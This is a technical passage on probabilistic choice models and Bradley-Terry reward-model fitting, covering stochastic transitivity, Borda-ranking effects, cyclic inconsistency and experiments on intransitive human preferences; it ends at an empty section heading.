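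Halff knew that preferences with a score and a distance of this kind satisfy moderate transitivity. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon prove the converse for finite sets of items. They rank the items by majority, use whole numbers as scores, and set the distance for each untied pair to its gap in score times a multiplier, which is larger for closer votes. Dividing the gap by the distance gives one over the multiplier, so the most lopsided pairs get the highest ratios. Adding a large constant to every multiplier makes the triangle inequality hold. Their version of moderate transitivity is slightly stricter than the usual one because it excludes the case where P(a,c) exactly equals the smaller of two unequal majorities, but no finite amount of data could detect the difference.

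Moderate utility rules out many patterns of preference, even though a distance also has a value for every pair. He and Natenzon show this by counting. For three items in a fixed majority order, with no two majorities the same size, weak transitivity allows all six ways of ordering the majorities by size, and moderate transitivity allows four. The allowed share drops below a quarter with four items and below a seventeenth with five, and it tends to zero as items are added. However, the score in moderate utility no longer determines preference probabilities by itself.

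### When two scores are enough

The distance has no effect only if the probability depends on the two scores alone. Ryan calls the less demanding version of this condition strict scalability. It allows F to have flat stretches but requires that u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when at least half the judges choose a over b, which excludes the unnoticed gaps that Fishburn allowed. Ryan shows that strict scalability is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity for finite and countable sets.

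*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) shows that strong transitivity is equivalent to a substitution rule: if at least half choose a over b, then a does at least as well as b against every third item. Two items that tie must then do equally well against everything else, so we can give them the same score and read F off the preference probabilities, with only one value for each pair of scores. The rule also ensures that F never falls as the first item's score rises and never rises as the second item's score rises.

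Simple scalability requires F to be strictly monotone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo showed in 1969 that this is equivalent to a condition called independence:

P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c) if and only if P(a,d) ≥ P(b,d).

Independence means that whether a does at least as well as b doesn't depend on the opponent. The proof gives a score that anyone could compute, u(a) = P(a,o), which is the rate at which a beats a chosen reference item o. Under independence, every choice of reference gives the same ranking. Without it, one answer might have a higher win rate than another against one reference but a lower win rate against a different reference, in which case the ranking depends partly on the reference.

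Independence is also equivalent to a strict form of strong transitivity, in which P(a,c) must be larger than both P(a,b) and P(b,c) whenever those two are above 1/2. (Tversky and Russo, like He and Natenzon, use the word "strong" for this strict form.) If exactly 2/3 of judges choose A over B, exactly 2/3 choose B over C, and exactly 2/3 choose A over C, their preferences satisfy ordinary strong transitivity but not the strict form. A partly flat link can represent these preferences but a strictly monotone link can't, because A and B do equally well against C even though most judges prefer A to B.

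### The pony and the rectangles

Strong transitivity sounds reasonable for items that differ only in quality. The standard counterexample, credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, concerns a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child always chooses the bicycle with the bell over the one without, but still can't decide between it and the pony.

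The belled bicycle beats the plain one with probability 1, and the plain one beats the pony with probability 1/2. Strong transitivity then requires the belled bicycle to beat the pony with probability 1, even though a bell should barely affect the choice between a bicycle and a pony. Moderate transitivity requires only a probability above 1/2. Preferences between language-model answers could easily follow the same pattern. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer with its typo corrected to the same answer with the typo, but the correction should have little effect on the choice between that answer and one that takes a very different approach.

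Tversky and Russo found this pattern in a perception experiment that He and Natenzon describe. Prison inmates in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles and had to pick the one with the larger area. Rectangle B was slightly smaller than rectangle A and similar in shape. Rectangle C had the same area as B but a noticeably different shape. The inmates split 50:50 between B and C, but they picked A over B 85% of the time and A over C only 67%.

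Strong transitivity requires the inmates to choose A over C at least 85% of the time, because they choose A over B 85% of the time and B ties with C. So no strictly increasing link fits, and neither does a partly flat one if tied options must have equal scores. Yet area alone determines which rectangle is the correct choice, and the inmates were trying to judge area. Even when an objective scale exists and every majority agrees with it, the scale need not determine how often people choose correctly. A moderate utility model fits these choices, with area as the score and a larger distance between A and C than between A and B.

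Monotone scalability can fit these three rectangles, but the fit may not extend to a fourth. If A scores highest, C in the middle and B lowest, and F is flat between B and C, all three probabilities come out right. But C now counts as larger than B in the model, because C did better against A. A fourth rectangle, A′, could have the area of A and a shape close to C's. If similarity works the same way for it, people should pick A′ over C about 85% of the time and over B about 67%. C would then do better than B against A but worse than B against A′, which violates weak independence, so even a partly flat link would fail.

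The effect also occurs in choices that don't involve shapes. He and Natenzon cite an experiment in which 21 Caltech students chose between lotteries. The experimenters first adjusted a risky lottery and a safe one to be about equally attractive to each student. A third lottery, plainly better than the safe one, was chosen over the safe one 95% of the time but over the risky one only 78% of the time. In a study of female túngara frogs choosing mates by their calls, call B beat A in 63% of trials, A beat C in 84%, and B beat C in 69%. Strong transitivity would require B to beat C in at least 84%. All these cases satisfy moderate transitivity.

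*Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) develops the same intuition into measures of how hard two options are to compare. For a given difference in value, options are easier to compare when they share features or when one is close to being better in every respect. The measures predict errors and inconsistency in experimental choices between two options. This matters for moderate utility because a distance computed from the items' features makes testable predictions about new pairs. If the distance were fitted separately to each pair, it would explain failures of strong transitivity only after the fact.

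### Judges who weigh the same attributes differently

The distance need not reflect any difficulty in comparing. It can also arise because people disagree. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, describe each option as a list of measured attributes and study models in which

P(x,y) = F( u·(x − y) / √((x − y)ᵀ Σ (x − y)) ).

Here x and y are the attribute lists of the two options, u is a list of weights, and the matrix Σ determines how much a difference in each attribute, or combination of attributes, adds to the distance. One way to derive this formula is to suppose that each judge adds up the attributes using personal weights and picks the option with the larger total. If the weights are normally distributed across judges, with mean u and covariance matrix Σ, the formula follows, and F is the cumulative normal curve.

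For example, suppose judges' weights on accuracy have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and their weights on humour are independent of these, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers B and C are equally accurate, but C is two units more humorous. Answer A is as humorous as B and one unit more accurate. For A against B, the ratio is 1, so A is preferred with probability 84%. For A against C, the gap in average value is still 1, but the divisor is √(1 + 4), about 2.24, so the probability falls to 67%. B and C are each preferred half the time. These probabilities are almost exactly the inmates' figures, even though the judges in this example never make a mistake.

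If the judges' weights are normally distributed, no majority cycle can form, however widely the judges disagree. The weights are scattered symmetrically around their average, so more than half of the judges prefer x to y exactly when a judge with the average weights would. The majority preferences therefore follow that judge's scores. This argument doesn't apply to Condorcet's annotators, because they form three equal camps, each with its own ranking, that aren't scattered symmetrically around a common centre. Assuming a normal distribution rules out such camps.

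So consistent judges don't guarantee a score for the group, and a group can have a score even when its members can't all have consistent rankings. He and Natenzon give six options whose preference probabilities satisfy moderate transitivity, and so have a score and a distance, although no population of people with fixed rankings could produce them. In one instance, 52% choose option 3 over option 4, 44% choose 5 over 1 and 44% choose 6 over 2. Everyone agrees on some other pairs, and given those preferences, nobody with a consistent ranking can hold more than one of these three. If everyone had a consistent ranking, the three shares would add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 140%.

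### When differences between scores are enough

Simple scalability leaves F free to treat the same gap differently at different heights. A function of score differences, F(u(a) − u(b)), removes that freedom. If u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), then moving terms across gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). So if a larger gap always means a larger probability, preferences must satisfy what Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition:

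P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) if and only if P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

A link from *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2018) shows that simple scalability can hold even when no difference model fits. When x is the higher score and y the lower, set F(x,y) = 1/2 + x²(x − y)/2, so that a gap between high scores counts for more than the same gap between low ones. Give A, B, C and D the scores 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0. A beats B with probability 0.5625, and C beats D with the same probability, so in a difference model A's lead over B would equal C's lead over D. A's lead over C would then equal B's lead over D, so A would beat C as often as B beats D. But A beats C with probability 0.75, while B beats D with probability 0.835. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because the mismatch is in the probabilities themselves.

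Such a failure requires at least four items. Davidson and Marschak observe that for three items, strong transitivity is enough to give a difference score. This result needs the strict form of strong transitivity, because with the three equal majorities of 2/3 above, A's lead over C would have to equal both A's lead over B and B's lead over C, which is possible only if all the leads are zero.

Gerard Debreu proved in 1958 that the quadruple condition suffices if the set of items is rich enough. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) uses a version in which a set is rich if, whenever a beats b with probability at least π and beats c with probability at most π, there is some item that a beats with probability exactly π. Lotteries can satisfy this, since one can adjust the odds by any small amount. Richness isn't necessary, however. Suppose items have qualities between 0 and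 1, and judges choose the better of two with probability 3/4 plus a quarter of the gap in quality. No pair produces a probability strictly between 1/2 and 3/4, yet the gap determines every preference.

A finite list of answers generally won't be rich in Debreu's sense, and Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition alone isn't enough for finite sets. The exact condition is the one the table calls acyclicity, which extends the quadruple condition to lists of comparisons of any length. It concerns any two lists where the second is made from the first by shuffling the first-named items among themselves and the second-named items among themselves. Under a difference model, the score gaps in the two lists have the same total, because each side contains the same items. The probabilities in the first list therefore can't all be at least as high as their counterparts in the second with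 one of them strictly higher. Despite its name, acyclicity excludes far more than majority cycles. In practice one can skip the lists and check directly whether some set of scores satisfies all the inequalities, because, as Davidson and Marschak point out, n items give n(n − 1)/2 ordered gaps and only n unknown scores.

Scalable preferences don't always fit a difference model, but in special settings a known scale can ensure that they do. *Reconciling dominance and stochastic transitivity in random binary choice* considers lotteries that mix a best and a worst prize, and assumes that the probability of choosing the better lottery depends only on the difference between the two lotteries' chances of the best prize. This assumption, strong transitivity and a mild technical condition together imply a difference model. Answers to a prompt have no agreed scale comparable to the chance of the best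 prize.

Unanimous choices also make it hard to compare differences in value. Everyone takes six cents over five and a large sum over nothing, so both choices have probability 1. A strictly increasing link would then make the two gaps in value equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They avoid this by assuming that all probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and admit that they have no better solution. A link that levels off at 1 would allow the gaps to differ, but then one could not tell from the choices by how much.

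The difference form is useful because it gives the gaps between scores some meaning. Under simple scalability, any increasing transformation of the scores reproduces the same preferences if the link changes to match. If the preference rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit as well as scores of 2, 0.1 and 0. But under the assumptions of the earlier example with two answers, training on the first set gives A, B and C probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, while training on the second gives 78%, 12% and 11%. A difference model excludes the uneven spacing, because equal majorities for A over B and B over C must come from equal gaps. It still does not fix the unit of the scores, and doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving the weight of the drift penalty.

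## What a Bradley-Terry fit returns when no exact score exists

Developers fit Bradley-Terry scores without checking whether the log odds sum to zero around cycles, and training settles on definite scores whether or not they do. For a single pair, the slope of the loss, σ(d) − P(a,b), rises with the score gap d, so the loss curves upward. If the judges aren't unanimous, the loss also grows without limit as d moves far enough in either direction. Xing shows that when the comparison graph is connected and the judges aren't unanimous on any compared pair, the average loss has exactly one minimum, up to a constant added to every score.

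This argument treats each score as a free number. A neural network that can assign any score to each answer has the same minimum, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

### The closest Bradley-Terry probabilities

Suppose judges choose a over b with probability p, and the scores imply probability q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p is

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

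It equals the extra loss per comparison from predicting q when the truth is p, and it is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. Overconfidence adds more loss than underconfidence when the same two probabilities are swapped. Predicting 99% when the truth is 90% adds 0.144, while predicting 90% when the truth is 99% adds 0.071.

Let w(a,b) be the share of all comparisons that are between a and b, and let q(a,b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)). Pukdee and colleagues prove that

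average loss = constant + Σ w(a,b) KL(P(a,b), q(a,b)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. To see why, take the loss that a perfect prediction would have on a pair, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is the entropy of the judges' choice, and no score can change it. Subtracting it from the actual loss on the pair leaves exactly the divergence. Training therefore looks for the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the judges' probabilities, and a pair that judges compared twice as often counts twice as much. If an exact score exists, the divergence can reach zero and the minimum reproduces every preference probability.

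Suppose judges compare three options equally often and, like Condorcet's three annotators, produce two-thirds majorities that form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives A, B and C equal scores, so every fitted probability is 1/2. The scores must be equal because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the data unchanged, and the loss has only one minimum. The average loss is log 2, or 0.693, of which 0.637 is entropy and 0.057 is divergence. A developer with one label per pair can measure only the total, which would be the same if every judge had flipped a coin.

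### Matching the number of wins

At the minimum, the loss has zero slope in every score. For each item a this means

Σ w(a,b) q(a,b) = Σ w(a,b) P(a,b),

where both sums run over the opponents b. The left side is the share of comparisons that the fitted model expects a to win, and the right side is the share that a really wins. The fit gets every item's win total right, and for a given schedule of comparisons it depends on nothing else. The scores therefore can't show which way Condorcet's cycle runs.

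Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, examine the case where each pair meets once. Building on Harry Joe's 1988 work, they prove that Bradley-Terry models can produce every set of expected win totals that any preference probabilities can produce, except when one group of items always beats the rest. Bradley-Terry models can only approach the totals in those cases. Aldous and Kolesnik know of no explicit formula for the scores in terms of the totals, so one has to find the scores numerically.

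Many different sets of preferences share the same totals. Of these, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest total entropy, and in this sense add the least information beyond the totals. Maximising the entropy with one Lagrange multiplier λ(a) for each item's total, and setting the derivative for the pair a, b to zero, gives log odds of λ(a) − λ(b), so the multipliers are the scores. Maximum entropy is a weak argument for the logistic link, however. Aldous and Kolesnik note that replacing entropy with another function gives a link based on the Cauchy distribution, and models with that link can match essentially all the same totals.

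### Equal sampling ranks items by Borda score

Now suppose that judges compare all pairs of n items equally often. Let T(a) be the sum of P(a,c) over the other items c. An item's Borda score, its average probability of being chosen over the others, is T(a)/(n − 1). Since the weights are equal, they cancel from the condition on wins, which becomes

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = T(a), summed over c ≠ a.

Include a itself in the sum, which adds σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides. The left side is then G(r(a)), where

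G(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), summed over all items c.

G is strictly increasing and is the same function for every item. Since G(r(a)) = T(a) + 1/2 and G(r(b)) = T(b) + 1/2, item a has a higher fitted score than item b exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They also add a small penalty on the squares of the scores so that a minimum exists even when some preferences are unanimous. The penalty adds λt to G, with λ > 0, so G is still increasing.

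The proof requires that each answer's score can vary independently of the others. If the score is instead a linear function of a list of features, the zero-slope condition only ensures that the model correctly predicts the average features of the winning answers. Two answers with the same features must get the same score, even if their win rates differ.

A Borda ranking can contradict majorities that don't cycle at all. Suppose the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. Fitting scores to equally frequent comparisons gives 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C:

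| Comparison | Judges' probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| A over C | 0.599 | 0.728 |
| B over C | 0.881 | 0.752 |

Majorities prefer A to B and A to C, but B gets the highest score because its large win over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to A. B's wins total 0.401 + 0.881 = 1.282, while A's total 0.599 + 0.599 = 1.197 (summed before rounding).

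The fitted probabilities are off by 0.129 on every pair because, with three items, an equal shift around the cycle is the only change that preserves every item's total. If the model lowers the probability of A over B by some amount, it must raise A over C by the same amount to preserve A's total, and lower B over C by that amount to preserve B's. Here the shift turns a 60% majority for A over B into a 47% minority.

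The example violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require at least 88.1% of judges to choose A over C. Strong transitivity rules out such a reversal when judges compare all pairs equally often. If most judges choose a over b, then a wins most of its comparisons with b and does at least as well as b against every other item, so a has more wins in total. Moderate transitivity doesn't rule out a reversal, because the example satisfies it.

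This example is adapted from Xing, who explains it by limited attention. Suppose A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and judges easily notice what makes B better than C but tend to miss what makes A better than C. The majority still prefers the better item in every pair, yet the fit ranks B first. The same probabilities could also come from judges who pay full attention but disagree with one another, so we can't tell the cause from the reversal alone.

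### Splitting the log odds into scores and a cyclic part

There is no general formula for the fitted scores, but there is an approximate one for preferences that are close to even. For small t, σ(t) is about 1/2 + t/4. Substituting this into the condition on wins gives, for every item a,

Σ w(a,b) [L(a,b) − (r(a) − r(b))] = 0,

where L(a,b) is the log odds of a over b. These are the equations for minimising

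Σ w(a,b) [L(a,b) − (r(a) − r(b))]²

over all pairs, which is a weighted least-squares problem. In matrix form, let M have one row for each pair, with 1 in the column for a, −1 in the column for b and zeros elsewhere. Let W be the diagonal matrix of the weights. Then

r ≈ (MᵀWM)⁺ MᵀW L,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which picks the solution whose scores sum to zero. Xing proves that if no log odds exceed ε in size, the error shrinks in proportion to ε³ as ε goes to zero.

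If judges compare all pairs equally often, the formula gives r(a) as the sum of L(a,b) over the other items, divided by n. This resembles a Borda score, but it averages log odds where Borda averages probabilities, so the two can disagree when preferences are lopsided. Suppose the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for A over C and 3 for B over C. Least squares puts B first, with 0.87 against 0.80. The Bradley-Terry fit puts A first, because A's win probabilities total 1.479 and B's total 1.354. The two methods disagree because B beats C 95% of the time and A beats C 88% of the time, a difference that is large in log odds but small in wins.

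The least-squares problem also splits the log odds into two parts:

L(a,b) = [r(a) − r(b)] + c(a,b).

The remainder c is the cyclic part. By the equations above, the weighted sum of c(a,b) over b is zero for every item a, so c is like a current that flows around loops, with as much entering each item as leaving it. We define the squared size of L as the sum of w(a,b) L(a,b)² over all pairs, and define the squared sizes of the score differences and of c the same way. The squared size of L is then the sum of the other two, because the cross terms add up to multiples of the weighted sums above, which are all zero.

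This is the combinatorial Hodge decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues brought to ranking from a branch of geometry. The cyclic part divides into local inconsistency, around triangles, and global inconsistency, around longer loops. If the inconsistency is mostly local, they suggest trusting the ranking's broad order but not the order of closely ranked items. For example, food critics might have circular preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

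The size of the cyclic part determines approximately how much a score must lose. When p and q are both near 1/2, KL(p, q) is about 2(p − q)². A difference of x in log odds changes the probability by about x/4, so the divergence is about 2(x/4)² = x²/8. Summing over pairs, the smallest divergence that any Bradley-Terry score can achieve is

about ⅛ Σ w(a,b) c(a,b)².

When Xing applied the formula to Chatbot Arena votes, its estimate was within about ten percent of the measured loss. The table compares the estimate with the exact minimum for four sets of preferences among three items, with equal weights. The cyclic share is the squared size of the cyclic part divided by the squared size of the log odds.

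| A over B, B over C, A over C | Fitted scores of A, B, C | Cyclic share | Exact divergence | One-eighth estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 | 1.33, 0.66, 0 | 4% | 0.0040 | 0.0049 |
| 0.599, 0.881, 0.599 | 0.98, 1.11, 0 | 31% | 0.0416 | 0.0556 |
| 0.667, 0.667, 0.333 | 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.0566 | 0.0601 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 | 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The estimate is a third too high in the reversal example, where one majority is 88%, and nearly exact when all majorities are close to 50%.

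The divergence doesn't indicate whether the fitted order agrees with the majorities. It is a twentieth as large for the cycle of 51% majorities in the last row as for the preferences in the first row, even though the fitted scores match every majority in the first row and no order can match every majority in a cycle. The cyclic share is more informative here because it compares the misfit with the strength of the preferences. But it depends on the weights, and with few votes per pair, sampling noise alone produces a cyclic part.

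Jiang and colleagues use the cyclic part to check individual placements. They ranked six films from Netflix ratings. For each pair, they measured preference as the share of customers who rated the first film higher minus the share who rated the second higher. The cyclic share was 30%. *Witness* and *October Sky* had nearly equal scores, and in two triangles containing both films, the average flow around the triangle was more than three times the gap between those scores. The researchers therefore advised against trusting the two films' relative placement. This check gave no reason to doubt the other films' positions.

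### How sampling decides the order

The weights reflect which pairs a developer chose to show people, and changing them can reorder the fitted scores even if nobody's preferences change. For example, suppose the log odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is small. Around the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, the log odds sum to e + 5e − e = 5e, whereas an exact score would require them to sum to zero.

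Since the current that enters each item must leave it, w(a,b) c(a,b) is the same on all three pairs around the circle. The three cyclic parts must add up to 5e, so with equal weights each is 5e/3. Subtracting this from the log odds leaves a gap of −2e/3 between A and B and a gap of 10e/3 between B and C. If C's score is set to zero, A scores 8e/3 and B scores 10e/3, so B ranks first.

Suppose 45% of comparisons are between A and B, 45% between A and C, and only 10% between B and C. The cyclic part for each pair is inversely proportional to its weight, so most of it is now on the rarely compared pair: 3.46e on B and C, and 0.77e on each of the others. With C at 0, A scores 1.77e and B scores 1.54e, so A comes first. If A is compared with B as often as with C, A and B switch places when comparisons of B with C make up exactly one seventh of the total.

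The exact fit also switches the order of A and B, so the approximation doesn't cause the switch. With the earlier log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, equal weights give A 0.98 and B 1.11, and the new weights give A 0.65 and B 0.49.

Unequal weights can also mislead when preferences satisfy strong transitivity. Suppose judges compare only three pairs, choosing A over C with log odds of 1, C over D with 0.1 and B over D with 1.2. The scores fit these comparisons exactly and put B ahead of A by 0.1. Yet 51% might prefer A to B in a direct comparison, and one can choose the remaining probabilities so that strong transitivity holds.

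The fit still has a simple interpretation under one scheme that compares some pairs more often than others. Suppose a developer samples both answers independently from the same language model, which produces answer a with probability μ(a). Judges then compare a and b with frequency proportional to μ(a)μ(b). The factor μ(a) cancels from the condition on a's wins, and the Borda proof still works with G(t) = Σ μ(c) σ(t − r(c)). The fit therefore ranks answers by their probability of beating another answer sampled from the same model, counting an identical answer as half a win. If the two answers come from different models, the factor generally doesn't cancel and this interpretation fails.

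With Condorcet's annotators, how often the model produces each answer then determines the whole ranking. Suppose it produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C beats the most common answer and B loses to it, so against a fresh answer from the model, C wins 54.2% of the time, A 50% and B 45.8%. The fitted scores are about 0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B, which implies that 58% of annotators prefer C to B, when only a third do. If the model produced B most often, A would come first, and if it produced C most often, B would.

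### What the score leaves out about the annotators

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They show that an item's Borda score equals its percentile among all the items, averaged over these contexts. Each annotator contributes only a ranking, so an annotator who cares a great deal about a choice has no more influence than one who barely cares.

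Ten annotators with consistent preferences are enough to produce a reversal. Suppose five rank the answers ABC, one ranks them ACB and four rank them BCA. Six prefer A to B, six prefer A to C and nine prefer B to C, so A's win rates add up to 1.2 and B's to 1.3. If every pair is sampled equally often, the fit gives B the highest score, although six of the ten annotators put A first.

A could also be the best answer on average. If the six who favour A value their first, second and third choices at 3, 1 and 0, and the other four value theirs at 2, 1 and 0, the averages are 1.8 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C. This is an instance of a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the fitted order may differ from the order by average utility even when every majority agrees with average utility.

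The annotators who rank the answers ABC could get the result they want by lying. If two of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 1.1 and A would score highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to lie, which is well known for Borda voting. To exploit it, annotators need to know something about how others will answer, and an individual contractor may not.

They also tested the Borda result in a simulation. Each item was a number a between 0 and 1, and a coin flip served as the hidden context. Items below 0.8 were worth a. Items at 0.8 or above were worth either 2a or 0, depending on the coin. Every item is therefore worth a on average, and the item at 1 has the highest average worth. But that item wins only 55% of its comparisons, the same as the item at 0.45, while items just below 0.8 win about 90%. The learned scores closely followed the win rates rather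 than the average worth.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their motivating example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2. If the 20% gained only 2, the average would be a loss of 0.4, but everyone would still make the same choices. This problem is separate from the absence of an exact score, because a Bradley-Terry score fits the preferences perfectly when there are only two options, as in this example.

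According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted order does match average utility if each item's utility varies around its average independently of the others and with the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition resembles the assumption of independent Gumbel biases, and disagreement between groups can violate both in the same way.

Their experiment with real preference data is harder to interpret. They used Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. They tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The rate was 3.7% with only the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% with both.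 The researchers attribute the last figure to Borda aggregation of the two objectives. But many other ways of combining them would also give a rate between the two extremes, and the dataset doesn't compare all answers equally often. The figure therefore shows a drawback of pooling the objectives but doesn't test the Borda result.

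## How far human preferences depart from transitivity

Bradley-Terry scores can fail to fit preferences for many reasons, most of them mild. A majority cycle is the serious case because no scores with an increasing link can represent it and no ranking of the answers agrees with it. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people's preferences really cycle. Many of their experiments give one person the same choices many times, so P(a,b) is the share of occasions on which that person picks a over b.

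### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, lists seven earlier experiments that looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity in people's preferences and found no significant ones. He tested whether he could produce such violations reliably, not how common they are. He designed five gambles, a to e, that ranged from a $5.00 payoff with probability 7/24 to a $4.00 payoff with probability 11/24. Each gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before but won slightly more often, and expected value rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore such small differences and take the larger payoff when two gambles were neighbours, but to take the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

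He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first choices showed signs of this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between every pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember earlier choices. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

Participant 1 chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but also chose e over a in 85%. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violations of five were significant by his test. One of the five explained in an interview that he chose the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they weren't. Asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am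 not sure."

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again screened the students, keeping 15 of 36, and tailored the applicants' profiles to each student's earlier choices. Those 15 students' choices were circular in 30.7% of triples, compared with the 19.9% expected from the best-fitting preferences without cycles.

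Neither experiment gives a rate for people in general, because the participants were screened. The rate also depends on how far apart the options are. When Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the gamble test, 13 met his criterion for circular choices with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability.

### Cycles from a person who is always transitive

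Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that violations of weak stochastic transitivity don't show that anyone's preferences are intransitive. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place closer to where she teaches that day, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her rankings are therefore ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. These are the same rankings that Condorcet's three annotators hold, but here one person holds all three, each on a different day.

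So we need a test that separates a person whose order varies from a person who has no order. Take any strict ranking of three items and count how many of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" are true of it. The count can't be three or zero, since either would be a circle, so it is one or two. If a person's choices come from a mixture of rankings, in any proportions, the average count must also lie between 1 and 2:

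1 ≤ P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) ≤ 2.

This condition, known as the triangle inequality, also applies to a group, with people in place of occasions. Condorcet's example reaches the upper limit, since three majorities of two thirds add up to 2. Three majorities of 0.7 add up to 2.1, so no mixture of transitive people can produce them. A person with circular preferences can agree with all three majorities, while a transitive person can agree with at most two. If a share w of the people have circular preferences, the sum is therefore at most 2 + w, so a sum of 2.1 requires at least 10% of them to be intransitive.

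| P(a,b), P(b,c), P(c,a) | Sum | Majority cycle? | Possible with transitive people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 1.53 | yes | yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.1 | yes | no |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.1 | no | no |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.25 | 1.65 | no | yes |

Another adviser in the same story prefers a to b with probability 0.9, b to c with probability 0.9, and c to a with probability 0.3. Her majority preferences form a transitive order, a over b over c, yet no mixture of rankings could produce these probabilities. By the triangle inequality, a mixture that ranks a above b 90% of the time and b above c 90% of the time must rank a above c at least 80% of the time, and she prefers a to c only 70% of the time. Majority cycles and violations of the triangle inequality can therefore each occur without the other.

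For up to five options, the triangle inequality is also sufficient, meaning that if every triple satisfies it, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the choices. It is not sufficient for six options. He and Natenzon's six-option example satisfies moderate transitivity, and therefore the triangle inequality, but no population with fixed rankings could produce its choices.

### What the triangle test found

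Tversky's five gambles contain ten triples, each with an upper and a lower limit, so there are 20 inequalities to check. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his data, six of the eight participants had choice frequencies that broke at least one inequality, but only participant 3's violation was significant (p = 0.01). Participant 3 chose a over d in 60% of trials, d over e in every trial, and e over a in 75%, for a sum of 2.35. Participant 1 broke six inequalities, but never by more than 0.15, which sampling error alone could easily explain (p = 0.34).

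They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they hadn't screened. Each student made 20 choices on every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Two of the 54 resulting data sets, both from the same student, violated the triangle inequality significantly, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers also checked 107 data sets from other studies, each pooling many people's choices, and found four significant violations.

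These results are good evidence against large violations but weaker evidence against moderate ones. Suppose a person's true probabilities around a triple are all 0.7, so that their sum exceeds the limit of 2 by 0.1. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.18, so this excess would usually go undetected. An excess of that size would need about 170 choices per pair to reach significance at the one-sided 5% level on the triple alone. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated the power of their full test at 77%, but that is an average over 1,000 random patterns of choice, not the power to detect the pattern that Tversky predicted.

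Forced choices can instead exaggerate intransitivity, because people who are indifferent still have to pick something, and near 50% sampling error alone creates cycles. Someone who flipped a coin for every choice among five gambles would have a majority cycle with probability 1 − 120/1024, or 88%, ignoring exact ties. The ten majorities can fall in 1,024 ways, and only 120 of them form an order. A count of cycles is therefore uninformative without a proper test. Tversky's clearest cases don't look like coin flipping, since a coin flipper would hardly ever choose e over a 85% of the time.

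### Models that predict intransitivity

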